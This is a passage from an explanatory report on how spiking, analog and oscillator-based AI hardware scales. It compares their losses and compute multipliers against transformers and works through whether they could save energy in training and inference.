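| 3×10¹⁸ | 2.87 | 3.03 | 3.26 or 3.30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.67 | 2.83 | 3.06 |

The backbone adds about 0.16 nats to the loss at every budget. Spiking adds more, but according to the paper's abstract, the amount falls steadily from 0.34 to 0.23 nats. This is the study's most encouraging result for neuromorphic computing. If the decline continued, spiking would eventually add almost nothing to the loss.

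However, the paper gives two different sets of spiking losses for the middle budgets. The table that compares the three kinds of model has 3.482 and 3.296. Another table has 3.4406 and 3.2564. A difference of 0.04 nats sounds small, but it is more than a third of the whole reported fall, and it changes the shape of the trend:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Spiking cost, comparison table | Spiking cost, other table |
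|---|---|---|
| 3×10¹⁷ | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.305 | 0.264 |
| 3×10¹⁸ | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.225 | 0.227 |

The loss falls by 0.03 or 0.04 nats at every step in the first set of figures, but in the second it falls quickly at first and then stops falling.

The second set is more likely to be right. Saunders and colleagues also list the losses of their individual runs, and the best runs at the two middle budgets reached 3.4413 and 3.2558, within 0.001 of the second set. The losses in the comparison table are supposed to be those of the best model at each budget, but they are 0.04 nats worse than those of models the team actually trained. Random variation between runs is probably much too small to explain the difference. When the developer of another spiking language model, discussed below, trained it four times, the losses varied by only about 0.002 nats. A revised version of the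 paper still has both sets of figures.

The safest description is that the spiking penalty fell by about a third between the smallest and largest compute budgets, and that most or all of this drop probably happened before 3×10¹⁸ FLOPs. This doesn't prove that the penalty has plateaued, because the flat stretch covers a single, roughly threefold increase in compute, and a slightly badly tuned model at 10¹⁹ FLOPs could have produced it.

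The 10²⁰ run can't show whether the extra loss from spiking keeps falling, because there is no dense RWKV model to compare it with. Extending the dense curve by another factor of ten gives a loss between 2.52 and 2.57, depending on how much one expects the curve to flatten. The extra loss from spiking at 10²⁰ would then be between 0.19 and 0.24 nats, which is compatible with either a continued fall or no fall.

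### From nats to compute

A gap of 0.39 nats between the spiking model and the transformer is easier to interpret as a compute multiplier, and the published losses are enough for a rough estimate. The multiplier is based on how much compute the other model needs to reach the spiking model's loss, assuming that loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute between two neighboring budgets. Czech and colleagues use the same idea, with a fitted curve, to calculate how much compute a badly chosen model size wastes.

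The spiking model reached a loss of 3.06 nats with 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Dense RWKV had a loss of 3.18 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 3.03 at 3×10¹⁸. Interpolating between these points on a logarithmic compute scale puts a loss of 3.06 at about 2.5×10¹⁸ FLOPs, so the multiplier is 10¹⁹ / 2.5×10¹⁸, or about 4. The transformer reached the same loss at about 7×10¹⁷ FLOPs, which gives a multiplier of about 14.

The two tables agree almost exactly at 10¹⁹, so the discrepancy in the middle doesn't affect these numbers. The factor of 14 is the product of about 4 for the spikes and about 3.5 for the backbone. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half the handicap therefore comes from using this version of RWKV. A spiking model with a better backbone might recover much of that, as long as the penalty from spikes weren't larger there.

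The 10²⁰-FLOP run reached a loss of 2.76, a little over halfway between the transformer's losses at 3×10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A transformer would therefore need about 5.8×10¹⁸ FLOPs to match it, which makes the multiplier about 17. For dense RWKV, the data show only that the multiplier is below 10, because the dense model's loss was still 2.83 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

It may seem odd that the multiplier didn't fall when the spiking cost did. The explanation is that loss curves flatten as they approach the irreducible loss, so later on the same amount of loss costs more compute. Suppose the transformer follows L = E + kC^−γ, and a spiking model always needs exactly m times as much compute. The gap between them is then

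gap = kC^−γ × (m^γ − 1)

The bracket is constant, so the gap shrinks in proportion to C^−γ as compute grows. With m = 10 and γ = 0.1, the gap is always 26% of the transformer's reducible loss, kC^−γ. If that reducible loss is 1 nat, the gap is 0.26 nats. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the reducible loss is 0.5 nats and the gap is 0.13. The spiking model still needs ten times the compute to match the transformer, even though the gap in nats has halved.

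The multiplier will fall only if the gap shrinks faster than the transformer's curve flattens, and the existing data don't show this happening. They don't show that the multiplier is growing either, because the difference between 14 and 17 comes to only about 0.03 nats, which small errors in the baselines or a slightly wrong model size at 10²⁰ could produce. Even if the backbone's loss penalty stays at 0.16 nats, the compute needed to make up for it will rise if the transformer's curve flattens at larger budgets.

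These multipliers count FLOPs as a GPU would perform them, including those for silent units. The spiking units fired at a rate of 0.36, so suitable hardware could skip some of that work. Whether this would make up for a factor of 14 depends on energy use.

### An irreducible loss that a transformer had already beaten

The fit puts the spiking models' irreducible loss at about 2.7 nats. Taken literally, this means that more compute would hardly help, since the 10²⁰ FLOP run was already within 0.06 nats of that limit. It also means that no amount of compute would let a spiking model match a small transformer trained with 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which had a loss of 2.671.

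The figure can't be a property of the text itself, because the transformer did better on the same data. It could be a limit specific to spiking models, if binary spikes permanently lost information that the model needed, but Saunders and colleagues don't claim this. In an appendix, they call the fit degenerate, meaning that very different combinations of constants match the data almost equally well, so the individual constants have little meaning.

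In a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor. The spiking loss fell from 3.44 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 3.06 at 10¹⁹. If the irreducible loss is zero, the factor is 0.89 and the loss at 10²⁰ should be about 2.72. If the irreducible loss is 1.7, close to the original Chinchilla estimate, the reducible part falls from 1.74 to 1.36, the factor is 0.78, and the loss at 10²⁰ should be about 2.76. These two assumptions imply very different limits for spiking models, but their curves differ by less than 0.01 nats at 3×10¹⁸ FLOPs and by only 0.04 at 10²⁰.

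The same arithmetic counts against a limit of 2.7. With that limit, the reducible part of the loss would have fallen from 0.74 to 0.36, and the next tenfold increase would cut it to about 0.17, giving a loss of about 2.87 at 10²⁰. The actual run's loss was clearly lower. This check is crude, since it uses two points and one extra run, but it suggests that the spiking models weren't yet close to their limit. Estimating the limit properly would take runs at budgets where the curve visibly bends, and any extrapolation to frontier-scale training depends heavily on its value.

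### Other spiking language models trained from scratch

As of early December 2026, no other group seems to have published an IsoFLOP study of a spiking language model or a replication of this one. A few groups have trained individual models from scratch, and one reports a much smaller gap.

*SymbolicLight V1* (Liu, 2026) compared a spiking model of 194 million parameters with a 201-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older transformer. Both trained on about 3 billion tokens of Chinese, English and computer code. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, averaged 8.90 over four runs of the spiking model and was 8.27 for the transformer. The difference in loss is 0.07 nats, compared with 0.39 in the October study. A smaller GPT-2 with 123 million parameters scored 8.96, about the same as the spiking model. By the 6ND rule, this spiking model would need only about 1.6 times as much compute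 as a transformer with a similar loss.

Much of the difference probably comes from how little of the model spikes. SymbolicLight sends binary spikes into some of its matrix multiplications, but continuous values carry most of the information between layers, and its attention mechanism uses only those values. Liu calls it a hybrid, "not a pure SNN". When Liu removed the attention mechanism in a shorter experiment, the loss rose by about 0.78 nats, although that run also differed from the full model in its training objective and hardware. SymbolicLight's results therefore don't show how much worse a network performs when spikes replace nearly all of its signals.

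There are also reasons to doubt the 0.07. Liu hasn't shown that the evaluation texts were absent from the training data. Code makes up 43.7% of the evaluation tokens and is so predictable that it greatly lowers the average. The models trained on the same number of tokens but with different batch sizes, so the spiking model got 5,722 weight updates and the transformer 3,814. Both models' learning rates warmed up over the first 2,000 updates, which was about a third of the spiking model's training but more than half of the transformer's, and this probably held the transformer back.

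Another transformer of nearly the same size, trained on a different machine, reached a perplexity of 6.97, which would make the gap 0.25 nats. Liu doesn't use this run as a baseline because only a summary of it survives. Still, the two similar transformers differ by more than twice the original gap, so the gap can't be known very precisely.

Liu also trained a larger version, with 0.87 billion parameters, on 48.8 billion tokens. It has no matched transformer, and it used a different tokenizer and text mixture from the smaller model, so the two sizes can't form a scaling curve. Its perplexity was 14.17 on one evaluation set and 22.53 on another. That is a difference in loss of 0.46 nats due only to the choice of test text, which is larger than the entire gap between spiking models and transformers in the October study.

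Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronSpark*, trained a still larger model, with 1.16 billion parameters, on 2.1 billion tokens. They mainly wanted to fix a problem from their early attempts, in which neurons tended either to fire at almost every token, so that their output carried no information, or to stop firing and learning. A fixed threshold is the same for a comma as for an important noun. They instead made each neuron's threshold, leak and input strength depend on the current token, and training became stable. Versions without this feature, or without the controls that support it, failed to converge with the same training recipe.

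This is useful evidence that spiking models of that size can be trained from scratch, but one model can't show a trend. Tang and colleagues call their work a feasibility study and stopped training at 2.1 billion tokens because their rented computing time ran out.

NeuronSpark's reported average score on eight tests is 40.0%, which is 95.2% of the score of a fully trained Pythia, a conventional transformer, and 93.2% of the score of Mamba, a recurrent model without spikes. These percentages overstate how close NeuronSpark comes to the other models, because most of the tests are multiple-choice and guessing would average about 34%. NeuronSpark's advantage over guessing is about three-quarters of Pythia's and two-thirds of Mamba's.

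Even NeuronSpark's training compute is hard to estimate, because the model takes 12 internal steps for each token. Without counting those steps separately, the 6ND rule gives 1.5×10¹⁹ FLOPs, slightly above the largest budget in the October study's main grid. If each step counts as a full pass through the network, the figure is about 1.8×10²⁰.

Spiking models converted from an ordinary transformer are even harder to compare with transformers trained from scratch. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes two, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, that match many open-source transformers after further training on less than 2% as much data. Counting only that further training would give a compute multiplier of about 1/50, which is wrong as a measure of how well spiking models learn because it omits the compute used to train the original transformer.

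### Vision models and other "scaling laws"

Spiking image models have a longer record than spiking language models. *Scaling Spike-driven Transformer with Efficient Spike Firing Approximation Training* (2024) reports ImageNet results for six sizes of one spiking architecture. Accuracy rises from 75.3% with 5 million parameters to 78.5% with 10 million, 80.6% with 52 million and 84.7% with 173 million. An 83-million-parameter version scored 83.2%, while conventional networks of about 90 million parameters scored 83.8% and 84.0%. These are strong results, but they don't show how accuracy changes with compute, so they aren't the kind of scaling law forecasters need.

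The architecture didn't scale well at first, so the researchers tried pretraining it to fill in hidden parts of images, a method that helps large conventional networks. This fixed the problem when the neurons sent small whole numbers during training, but not when they sent ordinary binary spikes.

The researchers also measured how many independent directions the network's internal representations used. This number shrank during training with binary spikes, but grew and then leveled off with whole numbers. They suspect that binary spikes discard information that larger models would otherwise learn to use.

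SpikeGPT uses binary spikes, so some of the disadvantage of spiking in the October study might come from binary spikes rather than from spiking in general. The winner-take-all and adaptive-neuron language models from April 2026 use whole-number spikes in training, but their two-size comparisons are too limited to show whether this affects scaling. An IsoFLOP study with whole-number spikes would test this fairly directly.

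Two other papers describe spiking "scaling laws" of a different kind. *Closing the Theory-Practice Gap in Spiking Transformers via Effective Dimension* (2026) examines how many spikes a network needs to imitate ordinary attention. In theory, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of spikes, so halving the error takes four times as many. In a small synthetic test, an error of 0.10 took about 2,850 spikes and an error of 0.05 took about 10,400, or 3.7 times as many. This matters for energy use because greater precision requires more spikes, but it doesn't show how a model's loss improves with training.

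Zhang, Han and Xia (2026), in *Power-Law Scaling in the Classification Performance of Small-Scale Spiking Neural Networks*, simulated networks of one to three neurons and asked a simple classifier to identify the input from their spikes. Accuracy fell as a power law when the number of possible categories rose from 2 to 30. This law describes how quickly a tiny network runs out of capacity. The number of neurons made relatively little difference, and a study of at most three neurons provides little evidence about large models.

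## What do the first scaling measurements of analog and physics-based systems show?

The first scaling curves for analog in-memory computing came out in September 2026, a month before the first ones for spiking language models, and they appear better. In simulation, transformers trained on analog arrays improve with size almost as fast as transformers trained digitally and need only about 1.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss. However, nobody has trained anything close to these models on a physical array, and the fitted formula becomes implausible for models not much larger than the largest one simulated. Machines that compute with physical dynamics don't yet have a scaling law that forecasters could use.

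### Training a transformer on simulated arrays

In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) used an IBM simulator of analog arrays, with the simulated devices fitted to measurements of electrochemical memory cells, a type of programmable resistor.

Training a layer takes three matrix operations. The forward pass multiplies the layer's input x by its weights W. The backward pass multiplies the error δ, which arrives from the layer above, by the same weights turned on their side. The third operation works out how each weight should change, by multiplying inputs by errors and averaging over the B examples in a batch:

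G = (1/B) Σ δ_b x_bᵀ

A crossbar suits the first two operations because the weights stay in place and the same array can work in both directions. Wu and colleagues handle the third digitally, along with the optimizer (which turns gradients into weight changes), the attention scores and the normalization steps.

One of the three operations stays digital, and that is about a third of the arithmetic, since each operation accounts for 2 of the 6 FLOPs per parameter per token in the 6ND rule. If digital operations used as much energy as before and analog ones used none, training would still take a third of the original energy. In principle, an array could also make the weight changes in place, many at a time, which would save much more.

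Their main reason for not doing so is that gradients mostly cancel out. One training example pushes a weight up and another pushes it down, and the useful signal is the small difference. In Wu and colleagues' example, +10.0 and −9.9 add up to 0.1, but hardware that rounds to the nearest half would store −9.9 as −10 and get zero. In a digital test on a small model, storing weights or activations in 8 bits instead of 16 did almost no harm, but doing the same to gradients badly damaged training. Every write to the array also adds some error, so it is better to add up a whole batch's gradients digitally and write once.

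The writing itself happens in pulses. Each electrical pulse moves a device's conductance by a small step, and the simulated cells have only about 1,000 such steps in their range. The optimizer often wants a smaller change than that, so the computer keeps a running total H of the changes it still owes each weight. If Δw is the conductance step and s converts conductance into weight, then

number of pulses = H / (sΔw), rounded towards zero

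and the remainder stays in H. Suppose one pulse changes a weight by 0.0001 and the optimizer asks for +0.00004 at every update. Nothing happens for two updates. At the third, H reaches 0.00012, the controller sends one pulse, and 0.00002 is left over.

The controller doesn't check the pulse's effect, although upward and downward pulses differ in strength and both depend on the device's current state. Checking would take time and energy. Wu and colleagues rely on training to make up for moderate errors, since the next gradient is computed from the weights actually in the array.

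Another difficulty is setting the range of the converters between the digital and analog parts. A converter has a fixed number of levels, so a range that is too narrow cuts off large values, and one that is too wide leaves most levels unused. On the input side, the computer divides each vector by its largest entry to fit it between −1 and 1, then multiplies the result by that entry afterwards. The output can't be rescaled this way because it is already a current, so Wu and colleagues set its range in advance, in proportion to the square root of the layer's width, because sums of many random terms grow at about that rate. If a value still exceeds the range, the system halves the input and reads the array again.

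The conversion factor s also helps when layers get wider. Wider layers need smaller starting weights to train stably, but the device's conductance steps are too coarse to represent very small values accurately. Adjusting s to the width lets the conductances use much of their range in every layer.

Without these measures, training failed. Wu and colleagues tried a 2020 method for mixed analog and digital training at three model sizes, and the loss was about 10.8 at each. A model that guesses at random from their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has a loss of ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8, so those models had learned essentially nothing.

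### How far the curves can be trusted

The main experiment used five transformers, from 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters. Wu and colleagues trained each one both digitally and in simulated analog hardware, on web text, with the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They list the losses, in nats, for the three smallest:

| Parameters | Digital | Analog | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
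| 6.8 million | 6.35 | 6.61 | 0.26 |
| 16.0 million | 5.30 | 5.62 | 0.32 |
| 29.9 million | 4.55 | 4.87 | 0.32 |

Across all five sizes, loss fell with model size N as N^−0.231 for analog training and N^−0.238 for digital training, so doubling the model cuts the loss by about 15% either way. Kaplan and colleagues found a cut of only 5% per doubling, but here each doubling of the model also doubles the training text.

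The fitted exponents also imply that the two largest analog models had losses about 6% higher than their digital counterparts, a gap of roughly 0.2 nats at 123.6 million parameters. So the gap probably shrank in nats at the top of the range but stayed fairly steady as a share of the loss.

By the same interpolation used for the spiking models, a digital transformer would need about 23 million parameters to match the 30-million-parameter analog one. That is 1.3 times fewer parameters and 1.3 times fewer tokens, so the compute multiplier is about 1.7. It is about the same at 16 million parameters. The multiplier for spiking models was 14 or more. The gap isn't very surprising, because the analog system runs an ordinary transformer with some arithmetic errors, while SpikeGPT is a different kind of network.

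The difference between the two exponents is too small to interpret. If the measured exponents were exact, the ratio of the analog model's loss to the digital model's would grow by another 5% with a thousandfold increase in size. But the exponents would have been equal if the largest analog model's loss had been about 0.08 nats lower. Wu and colleagues ran each condition with only one random seed and used the same peak learning rate at every size, which probably didn't suit every size equally well.

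A bigger problem is that the formula has no term for irreducible loss. Extended from the 30-million-parameter models to a trillion parameters, it gives a loss of 0.38 nats for digital training and 0.44 for analog. A loss of 0.38 would mean the model was choosing, on average, between about 1.5 equally likely tokens, and ordinary text is much less predictable than that. The corrected Chinchilla constants put the irreducible loss at 1.82 nats. The digital curve falls below this level at about 1.4 billion parameters, only 11 times the size of the largest model in the study. The irreducible loss for the study's text will differ somewhat, but probably not enough to make the extrapolation valid.

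The exponent for the digital losses in the table even rises with model size, from about 0.21 between the first two sizes to 0.25 between the next two, whereas a curve that approaches a limit should get flatter. The smallest model received only 278 weight updates, so it may have been unusually badly trained, which would make the fit too steep. Wu and colleagues call the fits preliminary guides for choosing the next model size and say that they can't establish an asymptotic law.

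The study also trained only one model size per compute budget, rather than several as in an IsoFLOP study, so it can't show whether 20 tokens per parameter is the right ratio for analog training. Its largest run used about 2×10¹⁸ FLOPs, a fifth of the largest budget in the main spiking grid.

A real chip may not behave like the simulated one. The simulation uses 16-bit converters for inputs and 9-bit converters for outputs, but Wu and colleagues didn't model how much energy, chip area and time such precise converters would need. Converters that use fewer resources may not be precise enough. In a small model that predicts text one character at a time, cutting the output converters from 8 bits to 4 raised the loss from 2.33 to 3.53.

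Another test on the same kind of text suggests that reading the arrays causes most of the remaining gap. An eight-layer model had a loss of 1.84 with digital training and 1.89 with the full analog method. The loss was 1.85 when Wu and colleagues made the converters and reads perfect but kept the imperfect writes. If that also holds for larger models, analog training depends most on the converters and read circuits, and nobody has counted their overhead here.

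The results also depend on the device. With an earlier version of the method, the same eight-layer model reached 1.86 on the lithium-based cells used for the scaling runs, 2.04 to 2.27 on four models of resistive memory, and 2.79 on phase-change memory, so a scaling curve for phase-change memory could look quite different. The simulator also placed each weight matrix in a single array, however large, including the vocabulary matrix with its 50,257 rows.

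Among the networks in Wu and colleagues' survey whose matrix weights are all analog, the largest one trained on real hardware had 205,000 weights, in a 2018 experiment. The transformer they simulated is about 600 times larger.

### Running finished models on noisy hardware

Researchers have gone much further with inference than with training. In inference, a chip stores the weights of a trained model and only has to multiply by them. This is easier because errors don't build up over thousands of updates, although there are also no later updates to correct them. Scaling depends on whether larger models tolerate noise better or worse, and the evidence on this is mixed.

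One approach is to train a finished model further with simulated noise so that it learns to tolerate the errors. IBM's *Analog Foundation Models* (2025) did this for large language models. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, list it among several studies of analog language models that stopped at 1 to 3 billion parameters. They consider such retraining impractical for much larger models and look for a way to avoid it.

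Their method is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They keep the parts that every token passes through, such as attention, on a digital chip, and put most of the experts on analog arrays. The experts with the largest weights also stay digital, because the error in storing a weight tends to grow with its size. In simulations of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, they used errors measured on a real phase-change memory chip, then increased them. The average accuracy on eight tests was 63.2% with everything digital, and otherwise as follows:

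| Digital share of parameters | Measured noise | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 58.5% | 49.7% |
| 5% (attention and output layer) | 62.0% | 60.7% | 56.7% |
| 29% (also a quarter of the experts) | 62.5% | 61.8% | 59.6% |

A 7-billion-parameter model loses only about two points at realistic noise levels, and most of that loss is avoidable. Noise does more damage in some parts of the model than in others. Attention holds less than 4% of OLMoE's parameters, but putting only attention on analog arrays did more harm than putting seven-eighths of the experts there.

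Protecting those few parameters takes a lot of energy, though. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that the fully analog version would produce about 2,300 times as many tokens per joule as the digital one, but only about 12 times as many with the 5% kept digital. Both figures come from a model of the hardware, not a measurement.

They also tested DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion parameters, using 8-bit converters. When the converters' errors affected only the experts, both models lost less than one point. When the errors affected the other parts too, OLMoE lost 1.6 points and DeepSeekMoE lost 6.2. DeepSeekMoE is the larger model, but its greater loss shouldn't be attributed to size alone, because the two also have different designs. For instance, DeepSeekMoE has an additional expert that processes every token.

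*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) gives the best comparison across sizes, and it used physical chips. It compared two ways of generating text. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, writes from left to right and can't revise a token, so one error can cause more errors later in the text. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens it predicts with the most confidence, so the less certain tokens can wait until there is more context.

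Feng and colleagues ran the models on a cluster of 16 analog chips with flash memory. The chips multiplied by the stored weights in the attention and feed-forward layers, and digital hardware did the rest. The researchers describe the noise as equivalent to random errors of about 15% in each weight. For the two smaller sizes, they trained matched pairs of models and measured loss. For the largest, they used existing models and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

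| Model | Measure | Digital | On chip | Noise tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 45 million | loss | 3.412 | 3.451 | 19% |
| Diffusion, 45 million | loss | 3.465 | 3.494 | 27% |
| Autoregressive, 125 million | loss | 3.183 | 3.207 | 28% |
| Diffusion, 125 million | loss | 3.236 | 3.242 | 58% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion (autoregressive) | accuracy | 74.8% | 51.2% | 3% |
| LLaDA, 8 billion (diffusion) | accuracy | 70.2% | 62.8% | 9% |

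The last column gives the noise level at which performance gets 2% worse. Noise tolerance rises for both kinds of model between 45 million and 125 million parameters, and it roughly doubles for diffusion. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two model sizes.

At 8 billion parameters, tolerance seems to drop sharply, but most of the drop could come from the switch from measuring loss to testing on mathematics problems. Loss averages over all tokens, so a few bad predictions barely affect it, whereas one wrong number partway through a mathematics problem can make the final answer wrong. If Feng and colleagues had measured the 8-billion-parameter models by loss, the upward trend might have continued. The small models' results also don't show that a large analog model would reason reliably, which is what users would care about.

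The advantage of diffusion models over autoregressive ones looks more solid, since it appears at all three sizes. Feng and colleagues also tested whether the advantage comes from averaging out noise over many rounds, and found that drawing fresh noise in every round gave no consistent benefit over keeping the same errors throughout. Forcing the model to choose a token early did matter. In the 125-million-parameter model, delaying a forced choice from the first round to the ninth reduced later mismatches in the text from 85% to 30%.

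Extra rounds can recover some of the lost accuracy. With 64 rounds, LLaDA's accuracy on the chips was 40% lower than its digital accuracy. With 512, it was only 4% lower, but each answer took almost eight times as much energy. A designer can therefore use noisier hardware and compensate with more computation, so a curve of quality against model size alone would leave out the extra energy.

### An image generator made of simulated oscillators

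There is less evidence on how physics-based machines scale. The most prominent example is Unconventional AI's image generator, Un-0, which adds a natural frequency to each of the coupled oscillators described earlier. According to Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026), training sets these frequencies and the coupling strengths. To make an image, a computer starts the oscillators at random phases, and a smaller group, set to represent a category such as "volcano", influences how those phases change. After a fixed time, a decoder turns the main group's phases into pixels.

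The company reports a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 6.74 on ImageNet 64×64, a version of ImageNet with small pictures. To calculate an FID, researchers run real and generated images through an image-recognition network and record a list of features for each image. They then compare the averages μ and the covariances Σ (how much the features vary, alone and together) of the two sets:

FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

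Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones had 6 and 4, the FID would be 1 + 4 = 5. Lower is better, and zero means the two sets match in these statistics. A good score means the images are realistic and varied overall, but it can't be converted into nats or compared with a language model's loss.

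Un-0's score of 6.74 is respectable but well behind conventional generators. Wizwand's leaderboard *Image Generation on ImageNet 64x64 (train)* lists three conventional models with 2022 results of 2.07, 4.26 and 5.85. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* quotes the company as acknowledging that conventional generators still produce better images and make better use of their parameters. The parameter counts seem to support this. The largest Un-0 model has about 268 million coupling strengths, if every pair of oscillators has its own coupling in each direction. The leaderboard's best model has 296 million parameters, and its score is about a third of Un-0's.

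Un-0 does improve with size. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*, there are six models, with between 1,024 and 16,384 oscillators. Live Science gives scores for two sizes on each dataset:

| Dataset | Oscillators | FID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 11.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8.76 |
| ImageNet 64×64 | 6,656 | 8.41 |
| ImageNet 64×64 | 16,384 | 6.74 |

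On CIFAR-10, the larger model has 16 times as many possible couplings as the smaller one, and its score is a fifth lower. On ImageNet, the larger model has six times as many, and its score is also a fifth lower. As with SpikeGPT, two model sizes are too few to establish a scaling law. The results also relate quality to the number of oscillators rather than to training compute, and the scores measure the oscillators and the decoder together.

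The Un-0 simulation shows that researchers can train a large system of oscillators to make recognizable pictures, which was far from obvious. It doesn't show how much energy a physical version would use, or how well it would work with oscillators that don't quite match. Unconventional AI writes that Un-0 "validates that modern AI workloads can run more efficiently on physical substrates", but a simulation can't validate that. As of early December 2026, the company doesn't seem to have announced a successor to Un-0 or a chip that runs it.

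## Do neuromorphic systems reach the same quality for less energy?

Nobody seems to have shown yet that a neuromorphic language model can match a transformer's quality for less energy. In the most relevant chip test, a small language model on Intel's Loihi 2 used roughly half as much energy per generated token as transformers on a low-power GPU, but the test didn't match the models for quality. For training, the published figures suggest that a spiking model would need more energy than a transformer to reach the same loss, even with a counting method that favors spiking models.

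A scaling law that related a model's loss to the energy used to train or run it would answer the question directly, but there doesn't seem to be one. Saunders and colleagues counted floating-point operations rather than energy, and the study of simulated analog training left out the energy used by its converters. For now, answering the question means combining separate estimates of how many operations each kind of model needs and how much energy each operation takes.

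### The break-even condition

Suppose a transformer reaches some loss after C operations, each of which uses energy e_T. A neuromorphic system reaches the same loss after m times as many operations, each of which uses energy e_N. Here m is the compute multiplier. The neuromorphic system uses less energy if

m × C × e_N < C × e_T, which means e_T / e_N > m

So it wins only if its saving per operation is larger than its compute multiplier.

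At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the multiplier for the spiking models was about 14 compared with a transformer and about 4 compared with the same network without spikes. To save energy, neuromorphic hardware would therefore have to use less than 7% of a GPU's energy per operation in the first case and less than 25% in the second. The first comparison is the relevant one for choosing between a spiking model and a transformer, since the second measures only the effect of the spikes.

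Both multipliers count operations for silent neurons, which suitable hardware could skip. At a firing rate of 0.36, such hardware would perform 36% of the counted operations in the forward pass, so the multiplier of 14 would fall to about 5 and the multiplier of 4 to about 1.4.

Training benefits less, because part of the backward pass doesn't involve spikes. Two of the three matrix operations in training take spikes as input. The forward pass multiplies them by weights, and the weight-update step multiplies them by errors. A chip could in principle skip the silent inputs in both. The third operation sends the error back to the previous layer by multiplying weights by errors, which are continuous values. The surrogate gradient gives even silent neurons an error signal if they are near the threshold, so there are few zeros to skip. If the first two operations benefit and the third doesn't,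 training takes (0.36 + 0.36 + 1)/3 ≈ 57% of the counted operations.

| Where the hardware skips silent neurons | Multiplier over a transformer | Multiplier over dense RWKV |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14 | 4 |
| Forward pass only | 11 | 3.1 |
| Forward pass and weight changes | 8 | 2.3 |
| Everywhere | 5 | 1.4 |

The table assumes that spikes feed every matrix multiplication, which favours spiking models. On the other hand, Saunders and colleagues found that the firing rate climbs towards 0.36 as a model is trained on more tokens per parameter, so early training would take somewhat fewer operations.

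The energy case for spiking models is much stronger for inference than for training, because the energy a finished model uses per token depends on its size and not on how long it trained. If both kinds of model split their compute about evenly between size and data, a spiking model trained with 14 times the transformer's compute has about √14 ≈ 3.7 times as many parameters. If silent neurons are skipped, it performs only 1.3 times as many operations per token as the transformer.

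A company could train a spiking model on GPUs and then run it on neuromorphic chips. Training would take 14 × 6ND operations, 78ND more than the transformer's 6ND, while the transformer needs 2N operations to process each token once trained. Even if the neuromorphic chips used no energy, the spiking model would have to process 39 tokens for every token in the transformer's training data before it saved energy overall. For a transformer trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, like Chinchilla, that is about 55 trillion tokens. Generating text usually takes more energy per operation than training, which would lower this figure, but only a heavily used model could recover the extra training energy.

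Analog training needs a smaller energy saving per operation to break even, because its multiplier is only about 1.7 in simulation. But a third of the arithmetic stays digital. If the digital part uses as much energy per operation as a GPU, the analog part must use less than about 38% as much for the whole system to save energy. Even if the analog part used no energy, the total would still be 1.7/3, or 57%, of the transformer's.

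### How researchers usually count the energy of spikes

Most papers that report an energy saving for a spiking network haven't measured it. They count operations and multiply by a standard figure for each. *STEP* (2025), a benchmark for spiking transformers, and *Joint A-SNN* (2023), a paper on training spiking and ordinary networks together, both use 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a multiplication followed by an addition, and 0.9 picojoules for an addition alone. For a layer with M multiply-adds, a firing rate of r and T time steps, the formulas are

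ordinary network: M × 4.6 pJ

spiking network: M × r × T × 0.9 pJ

With a firing rate of 0.2 and four time steps, the spiking network uses 0.72 picojoules and the ordinary one uses 4.6, or 6.4 times as much. *Joint A-SNN* reports a 12.5-fold saving, calculated the same way.

By this formula, a spiking network uses less energy whenever its firing rate per step times its number of time steps (r × T) is below about 5.1. That threshold is easy to meet, since a network with four time steps would be below it even if every neuron fired at every step.

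For the spiking language models from October 2026, which use one time step per token, the formula gives 0.36 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32 picojoules per counted multiply-add. This saving of about 14 times would almost exactly cancel the multiplier of 14 if it applied to all of training. But if propagating errors backward still takes ordinary multiply-adds, the three matrix operations average (0.32 + 0.32 + 4.6)/3 ≈ 1.75 picojoules, and the saving falls to 2.6 times. The spiking model would then take about 5 times as much energy to train as a transformer with the same loss, and about 1.5 times as much as dense RWKV.

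By the same formula, the spiking model would use about a quarter of the transformer's energy per token during inference. It would have 3.7 times as many parameters but use a fourteenth of the energy for each. Factors the formula leaves out could reduce or eliminate this advantage.

### The energy of moving data

The main omission is the energy used to access memory. The hardware has to read and write every neuron's membrane potential at each time step, whether or not the neuron fires. *STEP* puts the energy of reading one bit from a 16-megabyte cache at 3.12 picojoules. At that rate, reading a 32-bit potential takes about 100 picojoules, roughly the energy of 110 additions.

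The other problem is the choice of opponent. Engineers who care about energy don't usually run networks in 32-bit arithmetic. They quantize them, which means storing values in a few bits. A chip can then break each multiplication into additions, one per bit, and skip the bits that are zero, much as a neuromorphic chip skips missing spikes. *STEP* compares three versions of a transformer with 30 million parameters, with modeled energies in millijoules:

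| Version | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
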